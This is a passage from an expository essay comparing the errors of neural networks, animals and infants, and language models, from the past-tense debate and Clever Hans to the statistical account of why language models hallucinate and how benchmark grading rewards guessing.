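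In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a 1986 book chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that made these errors although nobody had given it a rule. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a combination of features in neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants. A weight connected every input unit to every output unit. The training program presented each verb with its correct past tense, for example "come" with "came". If an output unit was wrongly off, the program slightly increased its weights from the active input units, and if the unit was wrongly on, the program slightly reduced them.

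Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through the list, it did well on them. They then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. The network immediately got worse at the irregular verbs it had already learned. For about twenty passes, forms such as "gived" were stronger in its output than forms such as "gave". By the end, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

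Rumelhart and McClelland took the U-shaped curve as a sign that children might not need an explicit rule either. They also found that the network, like preschool children, often left verbs ending in t or d unchanged. The children added -ed most often to verbs like "blow/blew", which were also the hardest for the network.

The "blow/blew" result also shows how the same error can be explained in two ways. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin, who had collected the children's errors, thought that "blew" sounds so unlike "blow" that a child may not realise they are the same verb. This can't explain the network's errors, because the training program always presented the two forms together. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested instead that such verbs are hard because their past tenses follow the least predictable patterns. Their explanation might be true of children as well, but we can't tell from the matching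 errors whether it is.

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, objecting first to the training schedule. The network's performance dropped exactly when the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 percent. They found no such jump in records of four children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, including when they began to say things like "goed". While one of the children was making these errors, the adults around her used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones.

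Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change. They argued that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know, and that their vocabulary grows explosively at some point. But Pinker and Prince found that this spurt did not always come before the errors. They also observed that a different mixture of verbs could have given the network almost any learning curve. Its match with the real curve is therefore much weaker evidence for the model.

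Their second objection concerned the errors that children don't make, which researchers will miss if they look only for human errors. To measure how strongly the network favoured "gived", Rumelhart and McClelland had compared only four candidates: "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". The network looked much less childlike when it had to produce past tenses for 72 regular verbs that were not in its training data. It gave "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", and for six verbs it gave no clear answer. Pinker and Prince counted 20 of the 72 as serious failures.

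Some of the matching errors may also have had different causes. The network could produce "ated" by blending "ate" with "eated". Pinker later argued that children say "ated" only when they mistake "ate" for the basic form of the verb and add -ed to it.

A system with rules can make the same error, which is the strongest objection to the inference from "goed". Pinker and Prince sketched a system in which every new verb suggests a rule, and a rule gains strength with each verb that fits it. To choose a past tense, the system multiplies each rule's strength by how closely the verb matches it. Early on, the special rule for "speak/spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, which gives 0.75. The general -ed rule has a strength of 2 but a match of only 0.2, which gives 0.4, so the system produces "spoke". After a few more regular verbs, the -ed rule has a strength of 4 and scores 0.8, so the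 system produces "speaked". They offered this as an illustration, not a serious theory, but it shows that we can't tell from "goed" whether children use rules. As in the third row of the table, both kinds of process make the error likely.

Pinker and Prince thought that patterns of error could help decide between theories that explain correct speech equally well, but they saw no value in a theory that explained only the errors. They compared such a theory to a model of a car engine that does nothing, which imitates a real engine's failure to start on cold mornings but can't run on any other morning either.

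McClelland and Patterson, who favored the network theory, later looked for predictions on which the two theories differed. If children use a rule, they argued, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it to any verb, whatever it sounds like or means. A network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning, which is what they thought the evidence showed. Such predictions are better tests than "goed", but they count only against rules that are acquired suddenly and ignore sound and meaning. The rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch gain strength gradually. In 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes published a model that learns many rules, each for verbs with particular sounds, and rates some as more reliable than others, so it is sensitive to sound too.

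Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. They thought the network's core ideas had still changed the study of language by drawing attention to the statistical patterns people learn from what they hear.

### What later networks showed

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with a more modern network. One part read a verb sound by sound, and another produced the past tense the same way. The network gave the right past tense for 99.8 percent of the verbs it had learned and for about 99 percent of new regular verbs. Its only errors on new irregular verbs were of the "throwed" type, with no blends such as "ated". The unchildlike errors of the 1986 network were therefore faults of that network rather than of neural networks in general.

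Kirov and Cotterell also made the test fairer by keeping the mixture of verbs constant throughout training. Their network showed no clear overall U-shaped curve, the more famous resemblance to children. This supports Pinker and Prince's suspicion that the training schedule had produced the curve seen earlier. But individual verbs did go back and forth. The network produced "clinged", then "clung", then "cling", then "clinged" again, before it settled on "clung". Some researchers have described similar swings in children.

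Kirov and Cotterell tested whether the network also generalised as people do by comparing its answers on invented verbs with those of adults in an experiment by Albright and Hayes. Its probabilities fitted the adults' answers slightly better than Albright and Hayes's own rule-based model did, but this result came from a single trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained twenty networks of the same design. The networks differed in their random starting weights, and each used one of two very similar lists of verbs. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly. On the invented verbs, their correlation with people's answers (1 is a perfect match in ranking, 0 is no relation) varied from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

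Since people differ too, Corkery and colleagues next treated 50 networks as 50 participants and pooled their answers. The pooled networks captured some broad trends, such as giving more irregular past tenses to invented verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. They did worse on particular verbs. For example, people usually left the invented verb "chind" unchanged in the past tense, while the networks preferred "chound". Albright and Hayes's older model matched people better on six of the study's eight measures, though this doesn't prove that people use its rules, and a newer kind of network might do better. The study shows that twenty networks can have nearly the same design, training and success, and still differ widely in how closely their answers to unfamiliar words resemble people's.

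Corkery and colleagues also tried stopping training after a tenth of the usual time. The networks' answers on invented verbs became more like people's, but the networks could produce the past-tense forms of only 6.5 percent of real irregular verbs, while any English-speaking adult knows these forms.

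## What have animals' mistakes shown about their understanding?

In 1904 many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. He tapped out his answers with a hoof, and he also seemed able to read clocks and recognise playing cards. An official study judged his abilities genuine because he could answer even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by looking for conditions in which Hans made mistakes. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners' expressions changed slightly when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when he saw the change.

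Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, could have reached his correct answers by calculating or by reading cues from the questioner. Only the second explanation fitted his mistakes, because he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A horse that was simply weak at arithmetic would have struggled with harder sums, whoever asked them.

### Signature testing

In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) argued that a century of comparing animals with people had produced much debate and little progress because researchers mostly asked whether an animal could solve a problem. He called this success testing. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) apply Marcus's principle that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour to machines as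 well as animals. They call it the many-to-one mapping problem.

Some researchers recommend looking for signatures, which are patterns of errors, limits and biases that narrow the range of possible explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, a good explanation has to account for all of an animal's signatures as well as its successes.

*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes a test in which an experimenter takes one hidden object from each of two jars and an animal chooses between them. Both jars contain a mixture of objects that earn a reward and objects that don't. The animal could compare the proportions in the two jars, or just avoid the jar with more worthless objects. If the jars hold the same number of objects, both methods lead to the same choice. They lead to different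 choices if one jar holds 100 good objects and 100 worthless ones, while the other holds 10 good and 50 worthless. The first jar gives a one in two chance of a reward and the second only one in six, but an animal that avoids worthless objects will choose the second. Capuchin monkeys seem to use this shortcut, while great apes and kea (New Zealand parrots) compare the proportions.

Researchers need such tests because they can explain almost any single result in more than one way. The usual alternative to a sophisticated explanation is associative learning, in which an animal links two things that have occurred together or repeats an action that was rewarded. Critics complain that someone can always construct an associative explanation after seeing the result. Researchers who favour sophisticated explanations can also explain away results that don't fit. When chimpanzees failed some tests of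 whether they know what others can see, researchers often blamed the design of the experiment. Bastos and Taylor propose stating beforehand which errors each process would cause, then running an experiment in which the predictions differ.

In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that this approach is as new as its name suggests, because some of the best earlier studies already narrowed the explanations this way. He also doubts that it can fully overcome the many-to-one problem. He seems right on both counts, since Pfungst was doing much the same in 1907, and an error, like a success, can have several possible causes.

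### Telling numbers apart

The best case for a shared process comes from how animals judge quantities. Researchers trained pigeons to choose pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order. The birds could then order pictures of up to nine shapes, although they had never trained on four or more. They had evidently learned something more general than a list of pictures, but their success doesn't show what.

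The pigeons' mistakes are more helpful. The pigeons were slower and less accurate when two numbers were close together. Bastos and Taylor take this distance effect as a sign that pigeons represent numbers as positions on an ordered scale. A person who counted both sets of shapes might lose count, but should find eight and nine about as easy to tell apart as eight and sixteen.

In other species and in infants, the limit on telling two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. This is an instance of Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference we can notice in a quantity such as weight is a roughly constant fraction of that quantity. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-old babies pictures of eight dots until they lost interest. The babies then looked longer at sixteen dots, but not at twelve. Jessica Cantlon and Elizabeth Brannon reported in 2006 that when monkeys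 and university students compared groups of dots too quickly to count them, both became less accurate as the ratio between the groups approached one.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that the brain's estimate of a number n varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of w × n, so that estimates of larger numbers are proportionally less precise. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers a and b is then

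P(correct) = Φ(|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. With w = 0.25, the model picks 16 over 8 about 96 percent of the time, 12 over 8 about 87 percent and 9 over 8 only 63 percent. It does no worse with 32 and 16 than with 16 and 8, because doubling both numbers leaves the fraction unchanged.

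This is much stronger evidence than a single matching mistake. The model predicts accuracy for every pair of numbers, nobody trained the animals to have this limit, and monkeys can't have copied it from students. But a second model predicts almost the same results. It assumes that the scale is compressed, so that large numbers lie closer together, and that estimates are equally variable everywhere on it. The errors therefore rule out exact counting, but they don't show which kind of approximate scale the brain uses.

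These mistakes also don't show that birds and people inherited the ability to estimate number from a common ancestor. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, from different structures, because each had to produce lift. The ability to estimate number could have evolved separately too, with different brains arriving at much the same procedure.

### The A-not-B error

A baby watches an adult hide a toy at place A and then retrieves it, and this is repeated several times. When the adult then hides the toy at place B while the baby watches, many babies of eight to twelve months reach for A again. Jean Piaget, who discovered this A-not-B error, thought that babies this age did not yet fully understand that a hidden object continues to exist.

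József Topál and his colleagues suspected in 2008 that the adult was misleading the babies. Adults usually make eye contact and talk to a baby while they hide the toy, and the baby might take this as a lesson that toys of this kind belong at A. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reports that 81 percent of ten-month-olds made the error when the experimenter communicated with them in this way. The rate fell to 48 percent when the experimenter sat sideways and ignored the baby, and to 41 percent when a curtain hid everything but the moving object.

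Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009), in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, then tried the task on dogs. The dogs searched in the wrong place on 75 percent of trials when the experimenter called to them and looked at them, on 39 percent without such signals, and on 17 percent when nobody was visible and a transparent string moved the toy. According to Yong (2009), in *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake*, the team tested about a dozen dogs. They also tested ten wolves raised by people, which did well whatever the experimenter did.

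Dogs and babies made the same error, and social signals made it more likely in both. Dogs' closest relatives didn't share the error. This pattern looks like a good sign that the same process was at work in dogs and babies. The team proposed that dogs came to share babies' sensitivity to human communication as they evolved alongside people.

But the same paper contains evidence that the dogs' error differs slightly from the babies'. In a further experiment, one person hid the toy at A and then left, and a second person hid it at B. The babies still searched at A, while the dogs no longer showed a significant preference for A. In *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (II)*, Jacob attributes this difference to the babies having learned from the signals something about the place or the toy, which remained true whoever was in the room, while the dogs had been trying to do what a particular person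 wanted. Topál and colleagues also concluded that the signals serve different functions for dogs and babies.

Other researchers thought the signals might not be acting as communication at all. Marshall, Passalacqua and colleagues (2010), in *Comment on "Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication in Dogs, Wolves, and Human Infants"*, proposed local enhancement, in which an animal is drawn to a place because someone has been active there. Fiset (2010), in a comment with the same title, objected that the search task was not typical and that the condition without a visible person was a poor control. In their response, Topál and colleagues accepted that attention and local enhancement play a part, but presented new evidence that human signals also matter.

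On the B trials, the experimenter first stopped at A with the toy, as if to hide it there. This might have distracted the dogs, or they might have been unable to suppress the habit of running to A. Kis, Topál and colleagues (2012), in *Does the A-not-B error in adult pet dogs indicate sensitivity...?*, removed the stop at A and the earlier searches there, and concluded that neither distraction nor habit could explain the errors. Dogs made fewer errors when the experimenter gave stronger signals at B.

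Two years later, Sümegi, Vargáné Kis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Do Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Commit the A-not-B Search Error?*, reported that signals at A during the B trials were crucial after all. With those signals, dogs made the error even without repeated hidings at A beforehand, so they can hardly have drawn a general lesson from such hidings, as Topál thought babies did. Sümegi and colleagues attribute the error at least partly to a "ready-to-obey" attitude. Dogs very keen to get the toy mostly ignored the signals and went to the right place, which suggests at least these dogs knew where it was.

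The partner doesn't have to be human. In *Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object"...* (Gergely, Compton and colleagues, 2016), some dogs met a remote-controlled car that responded to their attention by driving into a cage and pulling out a ball they couldn't reach. For other dogs, the car just circled the room. After two minutes, the car hid a ball in the same way for both groups, beeping to attract their attention. Dogs that had met the responsive car searched at A more often. This fits the idea that dogs trust a cooperative partner over what they have just seen. The car's movement and beeps while hiding the ball can't easily explain the difference, because they were the same for both groups.

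Psychologists still disagree about why babies make the error, which further weakens the comparison. Some think that babies forget the new hiding place or can't stop themselves from repeating a successful reach. Errors become more common when babies have to wait before searching, which supports a role for memory. But babies also make the error when the toy is in plain sight at B. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* argues that the error comes from how babies plan their movements, and points out that they make it even when nobody hides anything.

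Topál's percentages are weaker support for his social explanation of the babies' error than they seem. With two hiding places, a baby who guesses will be wrong half the time. The error rates of 48 and 41 percent are close to that, so the babies may have been guessing, perhaps because they were distracted by an adult who sat sideways and ignored them. The dogs' error rate of 17 percent is much lower than guessing would produce. Dunn and Bremner kept the procedure more natural and changed only where the adult looked on the B trials. Few nine-month-olds made the error when she looked at B, while those whose experimenter looked at A kept making it for longer. This supports some social influence but doesn't rule out the other causes.

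*Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) compared 56 procedures from 53 papers that used the task to measure memory, self-control and related abilities. The procedures varied in, for example, how long babies had to wait and how many hiding places there were, and even small differences can change how often babies err. We can't say that dogs err for the same reason as babies until we know why babies err, and there may be more than one reason. The same difficulty arises in comparing a language model's errors with ours.

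### Merged memories in bumblebees

Insects can misremember too. In 2015 Kathryn Hunt and Lars Chittka trained bumblebees to find sugar water at two kinds of artificial flower, one plain yellow and one with black and white rings. Minutes later, the bees preferred whichever kind had rewarded them most recently. But in tests one or three days after training, some bees that had learned the black and white flower first came to prefer a flower with yellow and white rings, which they had never visited.

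The bees' errors resemble human false memories, in which people may combine details from separate events. A bumblebee has about a million neurons, arranged very differently from ours, so any similarity must lie in how the two brains process information rather than in how they are built. The bees may have merged two memories into one. They could also have remembered separately that yellow and rings were each good signs, and chosen a flower that had both. In that case, they would have no memory of a yellow-ringed flower, true or false. People can report that they remember seeing something, which helps researchers tell these cases apart, but the bees could only choose a flower.

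### The monkey and the trap

In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave four capuchin monkeys a transparent horizontal tube with a treat inside. The tube had a hole in the middle that led down into a trap. A monkey could push the treat out with a stick, but only from the end farther from the treat. Pushing from the nearer end would send the treat into the trap.

Three of the monkeys never did better than chance. The fourth learned to succeed most of the time, apparently by following a rule about distance that could work without her understanding why. When Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything, she still went to the end farther from the treat.

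Some eighty years earlier, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had distinguished between kinds of mistake while studying chimpanzees on Tenerife. He gave a chimpanzee called Sultan two sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. Sultan first dragged a box to the bars, where it was no use, though boxes had helped him reach fruit that hung overhead. Köhler counted this as a stupid error that came from habit. Sultan then pushed one stick out as far as it would go and used the other to push it further, until it touched the banana. This couldn't bring the banana in, but Köhler called it a "good error" because it showed that Sultan had grasped part of what the problem required.

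Both attempts would score zero in a test that counted only successes. We can still learn something about what Sultan understood from the difference between them, although Köhler had to judge which errors were good, and a generous observer could mistake a lucky movement for insight. The capuchin's persistence looks more like Sultan's error with the box than his error with the sticks. But with the trap on top, she could get the treat from either end, so her old rule still worked. Her behaviour is consistent with following that rule, but it doesn't show that she was unable to understand the trap.

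### When failure doesn't show a lack of understanding

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, people who answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark know that it was Noah. In a 2020 paper on comparisons between people and machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a difference in performance may come from limits unrelated to the ability being tested. He recommended giving people and machines similar constraints before drawing conclusions.

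Bastos and Taylor report that apes did much better on the trap-tube task when researchers let them pull the treat towards themselves instead of pushing it away. They learned faster and passed the test with the upside-down tube. Pushing had apparently made the task difficult for reasons unrelated to the trap.

A study of 36 species used a version of the A-not-B task to measure self-control. New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, did poorly on it. But the birds had to follow a human hand as it moved food between containers, and they had little experience of hands. After being trained to follow hands, they did about as well as great apes. Bastos and Taylor suggest first giving every species an easier task with the same equipment. If an animal passes that and then fails the harder version, poor eyesight or confusion about hands is less likely to explain the failure.

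Researchers have tried to test what babies understand without requiring them to reach. The babies Piaget studied did not search for hidden objects until about nine months. But babies of three and a half months look longer at a screen that seems to swing through a hidden object than at one that stops against it, which suggests that they expect the object to still be there. Some babies in the A-not-B task have looked at B while reaching for A, though other studies found that babies mostly look where they reach. Researchers still disagree about which measure reveals what babies understand, because babies might simply look longer at whatever is more unusual.

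Mitchell applies the same distinction to machines. She and her colleagues gave puzzles made of coloured grids to OpenAI's o3 and to older versions of Claude and Gemini. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the correct rule but drew the wrong answer, for example because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Scoring only the answers would have understated their reasoning. When the models received the grids as numbers, the same scoring could overstate it. About 30 percent of their correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, while people with correct answers gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time.

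A test can also be unfair because the researchers overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term anthropofabulation for treating humans as the standard while exaggerating how clever they are. Someone who says an animal merely follows a rule of thumb may be assuming a person would have reasoned the problem through. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who is generally sceptical of humanlike explanations of animal behaviour, points out that simple and sometimes irrational processes also guide much of what people do.

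Other animals share many of our biases. Beran, in *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, describes perceptual illusions and cognitive biases that people share with other primates, and Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, argues that pigeons have some similar biases. A critic who compares a chatbot to a witness who never invents a detail makes the mistake Buckner describes, since John Dean, a real witness, did invent details.

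In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave human adults the same trap problem and found that they too tended to avoid the trap when it could no longer catch anything. Adults know what a hole does, so the capuchin's behaviour with the upside-down tube is weak evidence that she didn't. The monkeys' performance with the ordinary tube is better evidence, because three of the four never mastered it and the fourth learned only after dozens of attempts.

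## Why do language models make things up, on the statistical account?

Psychologists don't agree on why babies search in the wrong place, which is partly why babies are hard to compare with dogs. For language models, there is a mathematical explanation of at least one kind of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

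On the statistical account, pretraining produces models that state falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could stop this, but developers mostly judge models by tests that give points for correct guesses and none for "I don't know".

### Predicting text and telling the truth

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the argument. One of its examples is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People often write such sentences, so a program that predicts text well has to give them some probability. This is useful on a phone, where "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna". But when a model uses its probabilities to write, it will combine a name, a dish, a restaurant and a day that go well together, and hardly any such combinations are true.

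Models produce one word at a time, so a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" can hardly continue without adding a date. Kalai and colleagues think this matters much less as a cause of made-up answers than it seems to. Mathematically, we can rewrite any set of probabilities for whole texts as probabilities for each next word, and people also speak one word at a time.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that repeats a random document from error-free training text. But both predict new text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that models that predict well will make errors. They did so by comparing writing with an easier task.

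### The "Is it valid?" problem

Imagine a shuffled stack of cards with a plausible statement on each. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and are true. The other half are falsehoods, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to sort the true from the false, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can attempt it, because it gives every statement a probability. We accept a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold and reject it otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

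err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the proportion of cards that it sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the calibration gap. Take all the statements above the threshold and add up the probabilities the model gives them. Then add up how often the same statements occur in real text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

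The proof deals separately with the two ways of sorting a card wrongly. In the first, the model accepts a falsehood, which means it gave that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood appears on only 1/(2|E|) of the cards, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the stack. This is the source of the 2 in the formula.

Suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30 percent of real text, and so 15 percent of the cards. If there is no calibration gap, 30 percent of what the model writes will also consist of statements below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. If falsehoods far outnumber truths, this share is close to zero, and nearly all of the 30 percent must be false.

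We can check the formula on a birthday the model has learned nothing about. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about all the false cards and wrong about all the true ones, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 percent.

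### Why training makes the gap small

A model could avoid errors if δ were large. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining prevents this. Suppose that the statements above the threshold make up 60 percent of real text, but the model gives them 70 percent of its probability. We could multiply all their probabilities by some factor s and then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. This changes the average training error from L to

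L − 0.6 ln s + ln(1 + 0.7(s − 1)).

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which equals δ. Lowering s slightly would therefore reduce the training error, so pretraining should remove such a gap in any model flexible enough to make this correction.

A small δ is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet it perfectly. Calibration usually means something stricter. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to this standard on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and further from it after post-training.

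Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found a related gap. As pretrained models write longer passages, their text becomes more erratic than human text, because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next. Larger models did little better on ordinary prose. At the rate they estimate, reducing the problem tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. They measured a different quantity from δ, but their result is a reason to trust the theorem more for short statements than for long essays. This doesn't mean that long essays will contain fewer errors, because the drift adds errors.

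### Facts that appear only once

The formula is useful only if we know how badly a model must sort. For some facts, we can estimate this with a method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies in a forest, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her net. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20/100. To see why, pick any of the 100 and imagine that she caught it last. Its species would have been new to her only if it is one of the 20. The missing mass is the statistical term for the share of the forest's butterflies that belong to species she hasn't caught.

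Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. If five of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and two obituaries each give a different person's birthday, then sr is 2/10. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of new questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

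Nothing in the training text bears on those birthdays. We can therefore imagine that someone draws the right dates out of a hat after training has finished, so no method of training could help the model to sort them better than chance. With a probability of at least 99 percent, this leads to

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" picks the question with the fewest. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample of training text. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent, the formula gives:

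| Training examples (N) | sr | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.015 | about 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.118 | about 0.08 − δ |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 2.417 | none (the result is negative) |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The table shows that this is roughly right for 100 million examples and a small δ, but that with a thousand examples the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

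They also describe a learning method whose error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N,

or about 20 percent with 100 million examples. The minimum of 18 percent is therefore close to the best that anyone could prove. The method remembers every birthday in the training text perfectly. For any other, it picks a random date, except that it says "I don't know" as often as the text does in reply to that question.

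This method gets the singletons right, meaning the birthdays that appear only once in the text. Its errors are on the birthdays that the text leaves out, and the number of singletons helps estimate how many of those there are. So the errors in the theorem come from missing information rather than failures of memory, although real models also lose facts that were in their training text.

The method also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. People who write obituaries know when the person was born. A model that learns to give birth dates as often as they do will give them without having the writers' information.

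More data would help, but slowly. Cao and colleagues calculate how fast the share of singletons shrinks when, as with words, a few items are very common and many are rare. With word frequencies like those in one collection of stories, ten times as much text would reduce the share by only about a fifth. For computer code, where rare items are less important, the share would fall by more than half. The researchers expect ideas to follow a similar pattern to words, but they did not count ideas or facts.

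### Errors with other causes

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. Made-up references are among the most notorious hallucinations, though by the same reasoning they should be rare, since publications usually appear in several places, such as the author's web page, library catalogues and other people's references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

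Kalai and Vempala had already concluded that such errors are not statistically necessary. In the revised version of the 2025 paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means the singleton theorem does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would misreport a train timetable in its context, since the model could check its answer against the timetable.

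Kalai and colleagues classify such cases under "poor models", meaning either that no model of that kind could represent the facts well or that a particular one has not learned to. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, they prove that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G),

where C is the smallest number of choices and opt(G) is the lowest sorting error that any model of that kind could achieve. Older programs predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a program can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. With two choices and an opt(G) of 1/2, it must be wrong at least half the time.

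Newer models have similar trouble counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. People sometimes miscount letters too, but usually because they lose their place in a word whose letters they can see.

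Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and try to answer questions that are too hard for any system. For example, nobody can decode a well-encrypted message without the key, so a person or model that offers a decoded version is almost certainly wrong. Here too, "I don't know" would be a valid answer.

### Why guessing pays

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training can teach a model to abstain and has reduced hallucinations considerably.

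Kalai and colleagues think many hallucinations remain because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so even an unlikely guess is the better choice. The researchers looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

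They compare models to students who guess in multiple-choice exams and bluff in written ones. Some exams discourage this by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. If we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

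p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper gives 2 instead of 3, apparently by mistake.)

The *Nature* article shows how much the grading can matter. Two OpenAI models answered the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
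|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On ordinary grading, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave far more false answers. When instructed that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and moved slightly ahead of o4-mini, but its false answers rose to 76.7 percent. GPT-5-mini's weights were the same in both tests, so much of the difference in how often it made things up came from whether it answered at all.

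Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

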